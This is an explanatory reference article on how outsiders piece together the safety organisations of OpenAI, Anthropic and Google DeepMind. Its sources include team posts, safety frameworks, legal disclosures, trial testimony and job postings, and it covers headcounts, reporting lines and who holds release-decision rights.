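# How outsiders reconstruct the safety teams of frontier AI labs from public evidence

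## What would a map of a lab's safety teams have to show?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the main examples. Each has a safety organisation, which here means all the researchers, engineers and policy staff whose main work is to make its models safe, whatever their teams are called. None of the three publishes a full organisation chart, so job seekers, journalists, funders and researchers who want to know who does what rely on public evidence: team posts, policy documents, job adverts, the author lists of papers, professional profiles, interviews, and statements from people who quit.

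It helps to decide what the map should show before collecting evidence, because knowing how a company organises safety can mean having a list of team names or knowing who can stop a launch.

### The work, and why it rarely sits in one department

Alignment researchers try to make a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend, including in situations nobody tested. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to find out why it produces its outputs. Dangerous-capability evaluators test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safeguards staff protect products already in use by building filters for harmful requests, looking for misuse and closing accounts. Policy and responsibility work covers rules for how customers may use a model, dealings with governments, and questions such as fairness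 and privacy.

This work covers both products on sale today and models that do not exist yet. In the survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked companies to separate the two when describing their teams. It gave safety classifiers as an example of immediate product safety and interpretability as an example of forward-looking research.

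A lab has practical reasons to spread these jobs across the organization. Alignment researchers change how a model learns, so they need to work beside the people who train it. Safeguards staff need access to live traffic and the product's code, and policy staff need to work with the lawyers.

Independence is another reason. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that companies manage development and testing separately, so that testers can push for corrections independently. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility further. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, a large developer can meet the requirement for clear responsibilities by dividing them among several people. The executives who run research or products are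 responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, supports and monitors how they manage those risks. A board committee or independent body oversees the process, and someone else, such as a head of internal audit, checks that it is adequate. In a lab that followed this arrangement exactly, an outsider would find no single unit responsible for safety.

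*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers who worried about human extinction, and treats AI ethics as a separate field with its own methods. The two fields share terms such as "alignment" but differ in motivation and scope. So a team with "alignment" or "responsibility" in its name may do work that a reader from the other field would not expect.

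Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, points out that when safety work is spread across teams, two teams may each wrongly assume that the other is handling a particular risk. A map that shows only the teams, and not what each is responsible for, would miss that gap.

### Five meanings of "structure"

A map of a lab's safety teams would have to show each team's name and mandate, the job the lab has given it. These are usually the easiest part to find. The map would also need a roster of who belongs to each team on a given date, and the reporting lines between managers and the people they manage, which show how many layers lie between a team's lead and the chief executive. It would need each team's headcount, often given in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count two half-time people as one. Finally, it would have to show who holds decision rights, the power to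 delay, change or stop a model's training or release.

Knowing one of these often doesn't help much with the next. An outsider with a complete roster can count the team, but one with only a headcount still doesn't know who is on it. A team can report directly to the chief executive and have no power over launches, while every launch can require the approval of a reviewer three levels down.

The map has to show decision rights in the most detail, because many people can take part in a decision without making it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) put deciding, advising, auditing and overseeing under separate headings when it compared companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. The map also has to show which decisions each team has a say in. A lab decides both whether to release a model to the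 public and whether its own staff may use it first, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that outsiders know far less about how labs make the second decision. A team with a veto over public release may have no say over internal use, which can begin earlier.

### One team, two charts

An imaginary lab has a team of twelve, called Hazard Testing, whose mandate is to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. The team's lead reports to the head of research. We can draw the lab's chart twice.

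On the veto chart, no model is released until the lead of the Hazard Testing team signs a form, and only the chief executive can overrule a refusal. On the advisory chart, the lead sends the same test results to a launch meeting, where the head of product decides whether to release the model. The charts are otherwise identical, including the team's name, mandate, members and manager. The team could publish the same web page, job adverts and papers under either arrangement.

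A published policy that spells out the sign-off would show whether the safety lead must approve a launch or only advises the head of product. An account from someone who sat in the launch meeting might show this too. Launch timing is weaker evidence because it fits both arrangements. A lead with the power to block a launch may have willingly approved one that shipped on time, and a head of product who was free to ignore advice to delay may have taken it.

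A team's name doesn't show what role it plays in managing risk. In Schuett's scheme, the "first line" of defence manages risk directly and the "second line" supports and challenges it. A legal and compliance team belongs to the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance, and to the second if it only writes opinions and has no power to make decisions. Schuett also observed in 2022 that technical safety, ethics and policy teams at AI companies rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management, so an outsider who finds a safety team may still not know who is responsible for the risk.

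Even a correct chart shows only the formal organisation, which OpenStax's *Organizational Structures and Design* describes as the officially defined relationships and responsibilities in a company. OpenStax's *The Informal Organization* covers the personal connections and channels of communication that affect decisions but appear on no chart. Suppose the lead on the veto chart has signed every form for three years because a refusal would end her career, while the head of product on the advisory chart has never shipped a model against the team's advice. The advisory team then has more real influence than the team with the veto. A careful map therefore needs two entries under decision rights, one for the written rule and one, which will often be blank, for what people report about practice.

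### Who counts, and on what date

Any headcount depends on a boundary rule, the stated test for who counts as safety staff. The Future of Life Institute used a fairly strict one in its 2026 survey. It asked companies for the number of technical FTEs on teams "focused primarily" on technical safety research, and told them to count each person once, by primary team. This prevents double counting but ignores how people divide their time. The total leaves out an engineer on a product team who spends two days a week on safety, and it counts in full a safety team member who spends two days a week helping with product launches.

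The choice of counting rule can greatly change the invented lab's headcount. Besides the 12 people in Hazard Testing, the lab has 40 in alignment and interpretability, 60 on safeguards, and 25 on policy and responsibility. It also has 100 model engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety. Counting only the research and testing teams gives a headcount of 52. Including safeguards brings it to 112, and including policy and responsibility brings it to 137. The engineers' time adds ten full-time equivalents, for a total of 147. Each total is correct under its own rule for the same lab on the same day, which is one reason published headcounts for a single lab disagree.

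The same difficulty arises with figures from a real lab, the Chinese developer Z.ai. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute recorded 20 to 30 full-time-equivalent technical staff in Z.ai's safety teams, including a team for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. In the 2026 survey, the company listed a single "Safety Center" with "10+". Staff may have left, the company may have stopped counting the post-training team, or little may have changed, since 25 people is also "10+". Readers can't tell which from the two entries alone, and no other company's printed answer to the 2026 question includes a number.

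The Z.ai figures also need as-of dates. An as-of date is the date on which a claim about a team was true, which may be well before the claim was published. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its 2026 Index on 3 June and published it in July. If a lab had merged two teams in mid-June, the Index would have been out of date when it appeared. Someone who cites it in December as the current picture could miss another five months of changes. "As of 3 June 2026" is safer wording, though even that date may be too late, because a company may have filled in its answers some weeks earlier.

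Rosters go out of date faster than mandates do, because one resignation makes a roster wrong. A chart that combines sources from different dates, such as team names from spring and managers from autumn, may show an arrangement that never existed.

### Who needs which part

A job applicant mostly needs the mandate and the reporting line, to know what the work would be and who would direct it. A roster also helps them see who their colleagues would be. The total size of the safety organisation matters much less. Applicants who hope to influence releases should also care a good deal about decision rights.

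Journalists often want headcounts, because a number lets them compare what a company says with what it spends. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) used a "rough estimate" of staffing to suggest that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That argument depends on who counts as safety staff, and if safeguards engineers and policy staff are included, the group may be too large for one flight. A headcount is almost useless for a story about a launch that went ahead over internal objections, because the reporter needs to know who had the authority to approve or block it.

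Funders deciding which research to support also need headcounts, broken down by mandate, because a single total for "safety" doesn't show how many people work on each problem. If the labs already employ many people on one problem and almost nobody on another, a grant for the neglected problem may do more good.

A regulator mainly needs the map to show who reports to whom, who can make which decisions, and whether they have the means to carry them out. The *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to giving appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk, and to describing in their safety frameworks how they allocate those responsibilities. Regulators can ask a company for these details directly, but the public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information.

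Other researchers' needs vary. A scientist looking for a collaborator needs to know a team's mandate and the name of someone on its roster. Those who study how companies govern themselves need to know who holds decision rights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they set out who makes decisions and on what basis. Assessors cannot always find this out, even with a survey and an expert panel. In its 2026 recommendations to Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute called it "unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership".

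### What each kind of source can show

In the table below, "directly" means that the source can state the fact, and "indirectly" means that an outsider has to infer it. The entries describe a good example of each source, and many examples contain less. A direct statement can also be wrong or out of date. This applies equally to official documents, because in them a lab is describing itself.

| Source | Names and mandates | Roster | Reporting lines | Headcount | Decision rights |
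|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team posts and official documents | Directly | Directly, if the post lists members | Directly, if stated | Directly, if stated | Directly, for the written rule |
| Job postings | Directly | Not at all | Directly, for the advertised post only | Indirectly, from hiring activity | Indirectly, from the duties |
| Author lists | Indirectly, from the topic and affiliations | Indirectly | Not at all | Indirectly, and weakly | Not at all |
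| Professional profiles | Indirectly, from job titles | Directly, one person at a time | Indirectly, from seniority | Indirectly, by adding up profiles | Not at all |
| Interviews | Directly | Indirectly, from the people mentioned | Directly | Directly, often as a round number | Directly, sometimes including practice |
| Departure statements | Directly, for the team the person left | Directly, for the one person leaving | Directly, if stated | Indirectly | Directly, as one person's account |

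## What do a lab's own team posts and official documents establish?

Outsiders usually start with what a lab's own people have published, because those people know how its safety teams fit together. These accounts range from informal hiring posts to documents the law requires a company to publish. The best example of the informal kind comes from Google DeepMind's team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The team has described itself several times since 2022, in posts similar enough to compare.

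### Four descriptions of one team

In May 2022 DeepMind, as the lab was called before it merged with Google Brain in 2023, was hiring for two subteams of its Technical AGI Safety group. The Alignment Team studied how to stop an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes, and ran many small projects at once. The Scalable Alignment Team ran fewer, more focused projects aimed at making the most promising methods work on the strongest models.

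By August 2024, Google DeepMind had one AGI Safety & Alignment Team with two parts. AGI Alignment researched oversight and interpretability, while Frontier Safety worked on the company's safety framework and tested models for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind confirmed in a February 2025 hiring post that this team had grown out of the two teams from 2022. A later post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), describes the team to applicants, and *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reviews its research.

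| Date | What the team states | What it leaves out | What changed since the last post |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Two subteams, their mandates and the open roles | Leaders, headcount, any other subteams | (First in the series) |
| August 2024 | One team in two parts; four leaders (Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr); Shane Legg as "executive sponsor"; a parent organisation under Dragan; growth of 39% and 37% | Headcount; who leads which part | The two subteams are now one team, and Frontier Safety is new |
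| February 2025 | The same two parts, leaders and sponsor; how staff choose projects; goals for the year | Headcount; the parent organisation | Almost nothing in the structure; more work on monitoring |
| July 2026 | Shah as the team's leader; seven areas of research | Headcount; the other three leaders, the sponsor and the parent organisation | Deep alignment and stress testing are new areas; Frontier Safety now involves many teams across Google |

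In the third column, Farquhar and Shah name only Shah as leader of the whole team in July 2026, where the two earlier posts named four leaders and a sponsor. This doesn't establish that Dragan, Dafoe and Orr had stepped back, because a short hiring post may not list everyone. The 2022 post named no leaders, yet a talk from the period between the first two posts shows that both subteams had them. In that talk DeepMind listed Geoffrey Irving as lead of Scalable Alignment and Shah as lead of Alignment, with separate leads for projects such as capability evaluations (Mary Phuong) and mechanistic interpretability (Vladimir Mikulik). A map can therefore safely say that Shah leads the team as of July 2026, but saying that Dafoe no longer helped to lead it by then would need direct evidence. Carrying the 2025 names forward would be just as risky, because Google also reorganised in 2026.

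A full list of leaders shows who had a say in leading a team, but an outsider can't tell from it who managed whom. In a footnote to the February 2025 post, Shah compares Google's spending on technical AGI safety with that of a large funder, and he leaves out "Allan Dafoe's team" because it works on governance. Dafoe was therefore one of four leaders of the AGI safety team while running a different team outside it. The title of executive sponsor is even less clear. It suggests that Legg, a co-founder of the lab, supported the team, but anyone on it may or may not have reported to him.

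The research review describes the largest structural change in the series. Shah and Farquhar write that much of the Frontier Safety work happened inside their team in 2024 and has since spread to "a huge number of teams across Google". The team's size was therefore a fair proxy for Google's work on severe risks in 2024, but a poor one by 2026, because the team could shrink while the work grew.

### Working back from the growth figures

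None of the posts gives a headcount. The August 2024 post comes closest, with growth "by 39% last year, and by 37% so far this year". Over the whole period, the team therefore grew to about 1.9 times its starting size (1.39 × 1.37), but the posts don't give that starting size.

It is possible to get further, because people come in whole numbers and few whole numbers produce exactly these percentages. The calculation that follows is this reference's own, not Google DeepMind's. Call the headcount A at the start of 2023, B at the end of 2023 and C in August 2024. If the team rounded its percentages in the normal way, B divided by A must be at least 1.385 and less than 1.395, and C divided by B must be at least 1.365 and less than 1.375. Trying every value of A from 1 upwards, the first four that allow a whole number for B are these:

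| A | B | B ÷ A | C must be | Whole number available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25 | 1.389 | between 34.1 and 34.4 | No |
| 23 | 32 | 1.391 | at least 43.7 and less than 44 | No |
| 28 | 39 | 1.393 | between 53.2 and 53.6 | No |
| 31 | 43 | 1.387 | between 58.7 and 59.1 | Yes, 59 |

The smallest fit is 31, 43 and 59. The second row narrowly fails because 44 divided by 32 is exactly 1.375, and 37.5% rounds up to 38%.

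If the author cut off the decimals instead of rounding, B divided by A must be at least 1.39 and less than 1.40, and C divided by B at least 1.37 and less than 1.38. This rules out 18 and 25, because the 38.9% increase between them would become 38%. The next pair is 23 and 32, which puts C between 43.8 and 44.2, so C is 44. This small difference in method lowers the smallest possible team from 59 people to 44, and nobody outside the team can check which method the author used.

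When a reader asked in the comments under the post how big the team was, a team member replied that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible", depending on who is counted. The reply excluded people who worked on present-day safety or on adversarial robustness (making models resist deliberate attacks). That range rules out a team of 59, and 44 is the only whole-number answer up to 50 under either way of treating decimals. The reply therefore supports 44 but doesn't confirm it.

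That would be a mistake, because the result depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real teams. If the team counted a half-time employee as half a person, then 16.5, 23 and 31.5 also fit after normal rounding, and the final figure is inside the stated range. Transfers can also change the baseline. Suppose the team grew from 18 to 25 in 2023, then took in two people from another group and used 27 as its new baseline. Growth to 37 by August would round to 37%. The two periods may also overlap. If "last year" meant the twelve months before the post rather than the calendar year 2023, multiplying the percentages counts some growth twice.

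The team member also wrote that the growth figures used "one specific but arbitrary way of drawing the boundaries", and expected other ways to give similar percentages. The percentages may therefore describe a different group from the 30 to 50 people. For a map, the direct answer of 30 to 50 people as of August 2024, under a loose boundary rule, is more useful than an estimate calculated from the growth figures. Dividing that range by the growth factor of 1.9 gives roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, if the boundary stayed the same.

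The figures also have to be matched to the right date. The team republished the text on its own site as *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), with October 2024 in the title but "37% so far this year" unchanged. Growth of 37% by mid-August is an annual rate of about 65%, but by mid-October it would be about 49%. Someone who found only the later copy would probably assume the lower rate.

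### Written for applicants

Teams publish these accounts mainly to recruit and to build a reputation among people they may want to hire or work with. Farquhar and Shah, for example, explain how their team's approach differs from those at Anthropic and OpenAI, and say they do so mainly to attract candidates who like their team's approach.

Because these posts are meant to recruit, they are quite reliable on some points, such as the team's mandate. A lab has little to gain from misdescribing the mandate, since a new hire would notice within a week. It has more to gain from overstating how well the team works and how much the company supports it, so the posts are less reliable on those points.

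The slant is clear in the question-and-answer part of the February 2025 post, where Shah, who wrote it, responds to the worry that Google DeepMind is so bureaucratic that nobody gets anything done. He concedes that there is "non-zero truth" to this. He writes that bureaucracy causes delays and sometimes blocks things for silly reasons, but that the team can escalate important cases and work on other projects while it waits. He then argues that output per person looks similar to that of other labs or better. His evidence is what he calls a "very dumb baseline". Google DeepMind and Anthropic produced similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team. Shah doesn't give the size of either team, so readers can't work out output per person from the paper counts. He also says "of course I would say that", since he has a lot of influence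 over the team's work.

The answer about computing power is harder to assess. Shah writes that none of the team's current projects lacked it. For increases of up to 25%, he expected a given percentage increase in people to have about ten times the impact of the same percentage increase in computing power. This may well be true, but a team with vacancies would want applicants to believe it either way. Researchers on the team also mostly choose their own projects, and they are likely to choose ones they have the means to carry out. A team with too little computing power could therefore honestly report that no current project was short of it.

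In answers like these, admissions that make the team look worse deserve more weight than praise, because publishing them can hurt the team. In 2026 Farquhar and Shah conceded that their focus on future systems had probably made them late to useful work on present ones, which is more informative than their statement that the team culture is great. Part of that praise, the sentence about how anyone on the team can raise an objection "and they will be listened to," also appears in the 2025 post, so it is not a new observation. The questions are also useful evidence, since Shah was presumably answering doubts he was hearing from candidates at the time.

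Outsiders can check some of a team's claims later. In February 2025 Shah listed six goals for the year and guessed that the team would achieve four or five of them in spirit. One was a public roadmap for AGI safety, which appeared that April. Another was to show that debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, beats strong alternatives on a realistic task. By July 2026 the team was devoting most of its work on overseeing stronger AI systems to debate experiments but had not yet published them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met that goal.

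### Bodies with names, and what they can do

Hiring posts rarely cover decision-making authority, so outsiders need formal documents to learn about it. The most detailed example is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework for the most severe risks. It names a Safety Advisory Group and has an appendix on who decides what.

Before OpenAI releases a model that the framework covers, the group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. It can then recommend releasing the model, recommend gathering more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership, which the appendix defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so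 that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. Leadership also appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms.

Under OpenAI's written rule, the Safety Advisory Group can't hold up a decision, though a journalist who knew only its name might describe it as the body that clears models for release. Its position is close to the one in the advisory chart of the invented lab in the previous section, with the chief executive in place of the head of product. OpenAI deserves some credit for stating the group's limits plainly, since few companies would volunteer them.

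The framework doesn't name the group's members. It describes them as "OpenAI leaders" from across the company, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the same revision, describes them as "internal safety leaders". A group of safety team heads might give different advice from one that included heads of product. Without the names, an outsider can't tell which description is more accurate.

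Official documents can also be read as a series. OpenAI created the group in December 2023 with the first version of the framework, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies. In the April 2025 framework, the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions, belonged to the "OpenAI Board of Directors". In a May 2026 document, it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, so anyone charting the top of OpenAI's structure needs the later document.

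In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) also described an AGI Safety Council under Legg, whom the team posts name as executive sponsor. This links the team to a council above or beside it, but doesn't establish that the council can stop a release. For that, an outsider would want a written rule as specific as OpenAI's appendix and some evidence that people follow it.

A lab's framework sets out what should happen with every model. System cards, in which a lab reports how it tested a model before release, can supply a little evidence of what happened in practice, but each covers one model on one date. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of testing, the reasoning behind the release decision and any other decisive context. For a model beyond the "High" capability threshold, it also promises information about the safeguards. These promises don't cover the Safety Advisory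 Group's recommendation, though employees may ask for a summary of it. A system card could therefore explain a release decision fully without revealing that the chief executive had overruled the group.

### What a legal duty adds

Since 2026, some of these documents have been subject to legal requirements. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and presented it as explaining how the company meets new rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about that risk management or about whether they follow their own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

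When a legal disclosure describes a lab's structure, outsiders can rely on it more than on a blog post. An exaggerated hiring post may embarrass its author, but a false statement in a legal disclosure can bring a lawsuit from the state, and company lawyers will normally have read the disclosure first. Those lawyers also have every reason to keep the description short, because leaving out details reduces the risk of a false statement.

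OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for complying in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the one responsible in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. The document also lists who may propose changes, including a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness, so an outsider can conclude that both posts existed in May 2026. It doesn't show who held them or whether either was vacant, and it contains no staff numbers.

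For release decisions, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework. That is some reason to think the April 2025 rules still applied thirteen months later, unless OpenAI had revised the appendix in between. OpenAI also commits to publishing material changes to the new document within 30 days, with reasons, which is more helpful to anyone keeping a dated record.

The text published for the EU's Code of Practice is only the public summary. The code also calls for technical documentation that EU officials can review, according to the trade news site CIO Dive.

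Securities filings carry a comparable duty, because investors can sue over false statements, but they are less useful for studying safety teams. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reports headcount for the whole group, and nobody could work out the size of a team of a few dozen from that.

### Testimony under oath

Court testimony differs from all of these sources because the company doesn't choose the questions. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and witnesses described the company's safety teams to a jury.

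Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), a live report from the trial. He listed a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team, an alignment team, a model policy team that writes the document on how OpenAI's models should behave, and teams that carry out investigations.

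Kolter's testimony is a better source for a headcount than most, since he was under oath and his role gives him access to the company's leaders. But 200 is a round number with no stated rule for who counts. The live report doesn't make clear whether it is the combined staff of the teams he listed, or whether he counted part-time work. If it is their combined staff, the count is broad, because it includes policy and investigations as well as research. Kolter sits on the board and doesn't run the teams, so he was probably repeating a figure from a briefing.

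Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified for Musk. Managers told her at the end of 2024 that the team would close, and she left because she saw no other role at the company where she could do the work she wanted. When asked about the closure of that team and the Superalignment team, Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the research. The two accounts are compatible. Together they indicate that the teams closed and part of their work continued, but neither witness quantified how much stopped.

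Most outsiders read testimony in news reports, which can add errors. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that both teams would close, but OpenAI had broken up the Superalignment team that May. Campbell may have confused the two events on the stand, or the reporter may have done so when condensing her testimony, and only the transcript would show which. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it was deciding Musk's legal claims, so its verdict doesn't confirm what witnesses said about staffing.

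Testimony is most valuable on decision rights, because a lawyer can ask whether anyone has ever used a documented power. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, as *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* reported. In the slightly different wording of the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and the board may reverse them. Kolter testified that the committee had formally imposed delays, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). He has an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but this is a sworn statement that it has used its power, which no framework or team post could provide. His statement covers only the board's committee, and the public still doesn't know whether Altman has ever overruled the Safety Advisory Group.

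## What do job postings show?

Frameworks and sworn testimony appear a few times a year at most, but labs advertise jobs constantly. OpenAI's careers page has listed 785 openings at once. Like team posts, job ads usually describe the work accurately, but they mix facts about the current team with what its managers want it to become.

### Three vacancies, line by line

The three vacancies below were open in 2026. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* was on the company's careers page in early September. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* was open in March. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) is dated 23 July on the job board of AnitaB.org, a nonprofit for women in technology.

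| Line | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Agent Safety, in Safety Systems | Alignment Science | AGI Safety and Alignment |
| Manager | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Mandate | Make severe unintended outcomes from AI agents less likely | Experiments on AI safety, mainly on risks from powerful future systems | Reduce existential and catastrophic risk from AGI and later superintelligence |
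| Skills | Strong engineering or research; no safety background needed | Significant engineering experience; some familiarity with safety research | Three years in software or machine learning; safety research preferred |
| Location | San Francisco, three days a week in the office | San Francisco, at least 25% of the time in the office | London |
| Pay | $380,000–$500,000 plus equity | $350,000–$500,000 | Not given |

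None of the ads names a manager. The closest clue is the department OpenAI prints under the job title, which places Agent Safety inside Safety Systems, but this label can vary between listings. OpenAI's own site puts *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* under "Alignment", while its listing for the same job on an investor's job board puts it under "Research". Both would be right if Alignment is part of Research. Anthropic lists both alignment researchers and safeguards engineers under "AI Research & Engineering", which is too broad to place either group.

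In the skills line, OpenAI tells applicants that they don't need prior experience in safety or alignment, so some members of Agent Safety may have no earlier safety papers or safety job titles. Anyone who looks for the team's members by their past safety work would miss those people.

Advertised pay is less useful. Google DeepMind lists a range of $174,000 to $253,000 plus equity in the American version of its ad but no pay in the London version, probably because California requires employers to publish pay ranges and Britain doesn't. Anthropic lists the same range, $350,000 to $500,000, in ads for alignment and safeguards engineers. This looks like a company-wide band, so outsiders can't use it to infer how senior the new hire will be.

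The next step is to mark which lines describe the present and which describe a plan.

| Lab | Line in the ad | Present or plan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The team works on training, measurement and oversight | Present |
| OpenAI | Work on "future versions" of its auto-review tool | Plan, for a tool that exists |
| Anthropic | Seven "current topics of focus", from AI control to model welfare | Present, if someone keeps the list up to date |
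| Google DeepMind | Subteams for interpretability, control of agents and other work | Present |
| Google DeepMind | "We advise executive leadership on safety" | Present |
| Google DeepMind | Priority for hires in five areas, including deep alignment and agent control | Plan |

Parts of Anthropic's ad for alignment researchers were at least a year out of date by the summer of 2026. A copy from that summer, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), lists the same seven topics as the January copy. Both refer applicants to the system card for Claude 4, which came out in May 2025. Both also give ASL-3, the third level on Anthropic's scale of AI risk, as an example of "powerful future systems", although Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards that May.

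The verb tense in a job posting is only a rough guide to whether a team already exists. In *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, OpenAI writes that "we are building a misalignment research team", then describes the team's mandate and four areas of work in the present tense. A reader who skipped the first sentence would think the team was already complete.

The list of priorities in Google DeepMind's job ad is a plan, and it is easy to read too much into it. The list omits some work the ad describes elsewhere, such as building tools and AI assistance that speed up safety research. That work may already be fully staffed, or other work may have taken priority in the budget. The line about advising executives is firmer evidence. It suggests that the team has an advisory role, though a team that advises on most matters can still hold a veto on one.

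### A subteam of two

Informal job ads sometimes name the new hire's manager. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team advertised on online forums for a job on a new applied interpretability subteam, which would use knowledge of a model's internal workings to make products safer. The new hire would formally report to Neel Nanda, who ran the interpretability team, but Arthur Conmy would run the subteam day to day. Conmy, Nanda and Rohin Shah would set its direction together, and Conmy would usually make the final decision. At first the subteam would consist of Conmy and the new hire.

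The new hire formally reports to Nanda, but Conmy runs the work. A map could correctly place the new hire directly under Nanda or put Conmy between them, so it needs a label showing whether its lines represent formal reporting or who runs the work.

Most of this was a plan. When the ad went up, the subteam had one member, and it would have two only if somebody accepted the job. The ad is more reliable about past work. Conmy had already worked with another team, Gemini Safety, on similar methods for models in public use, which is good evidence that the two teams worked together. An outsider who watched only the careers site would have missed the subteam, because candidates applied through general ads for research engineers and scientists that also covered other safety jobs.

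Anthropic also separates the two kinds of leader. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, the manager looks after careers, performance and hiring, and works alongside a research lead who doesn't manage people. The company names Chris Olah as its research lead for interpretability. When a news story describes someone as "leading" a team like this, the person may hold either job.

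### OpenAI's empty post

OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* (2025) appeared on one job board on 18 December 2025. The role covers OpenAI's work on severe risks. Hardly anyone noticed the vacancy until Sam Altman wrote about it on X on 27 December. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, reported the exact pay as $555,000 plus equity.

Companies often advertise a job before the current holder leaves, so the ad alone couldn't show that the post was empty. The evidence for a vacancy came from the post's history, which Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* set out. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of the job in July 2024 and gave it to two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng. Weng left a few months later, and in July 2025 Quiñonero Candela announced that he was leaving the preparedness team to lead recruiting.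 The post therefore seems to have had no permanent holder for about five months before the ad appeared, though somebody may have been filling in. Rogelberg's article mentions only Madry, so a reader relying on it alone would overestimate the gap by a year.

OpenAI also wrote that the head would lead a "small, high-impact team" within Safety Systems, which gives a hint about the team's size as of December 2025. The head would also make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions". That wording fits OpenAI's safety framework, under which the chief executive makes the final decision.

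On 3 February 2026, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro had the job, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* (Tang, 2026). Scandinaro came from a safety team at Anthropic, so the announcement changed two labs' rosters. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* covered the same post by Altman, so the two articles count as one source for the announcement. The Decoder also quoted Scandinaro's own statement about the job, which counts as a second source. When OpenAI listed a Head of Preparedness in its governance document that May, outsiders could tentatively add his name, dated as of February.

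### Following an ad over time

To see how a team changes over time, an outsider has to save each job ad's full text, posting number, title, location and pay, along with the date of every check. An ad's first-seen and last-seen dates are those of the first and last checks that found it. If an ad was missing on 1 March and present on 20 March, the company posted it some time in between. For periods when nobody was checking, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, may have a copy of the careers page.

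Dates on job boards don't reliably show when a lab first posted an ad. Anthropic had its alignment ad on its own site by January 2026. One board dates what appears to be the same ad to 6 March, and another to 30 June. Someone who trusted those dates would count three vacancies. The posting number, which stays the same when the text changes, shows that the January and June versions are one ad.

Comparing copies of a posting also shows what the company edited. Between January and March, Anthropic raised the pay from $315,000–$340,000 to $350,000–$500,000. By the summer the title had changed from "Alignment Science" to "Alignment", while the body still described the Alignment Science team. This might be the first sign of a reorganisation, or somebody may just have shortened the title. Anthropic isn't strict about such names, and advertised for an "Alignment Finetuning" team in one ad and a "Finetuning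 Alignment" team in Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Honesty*.

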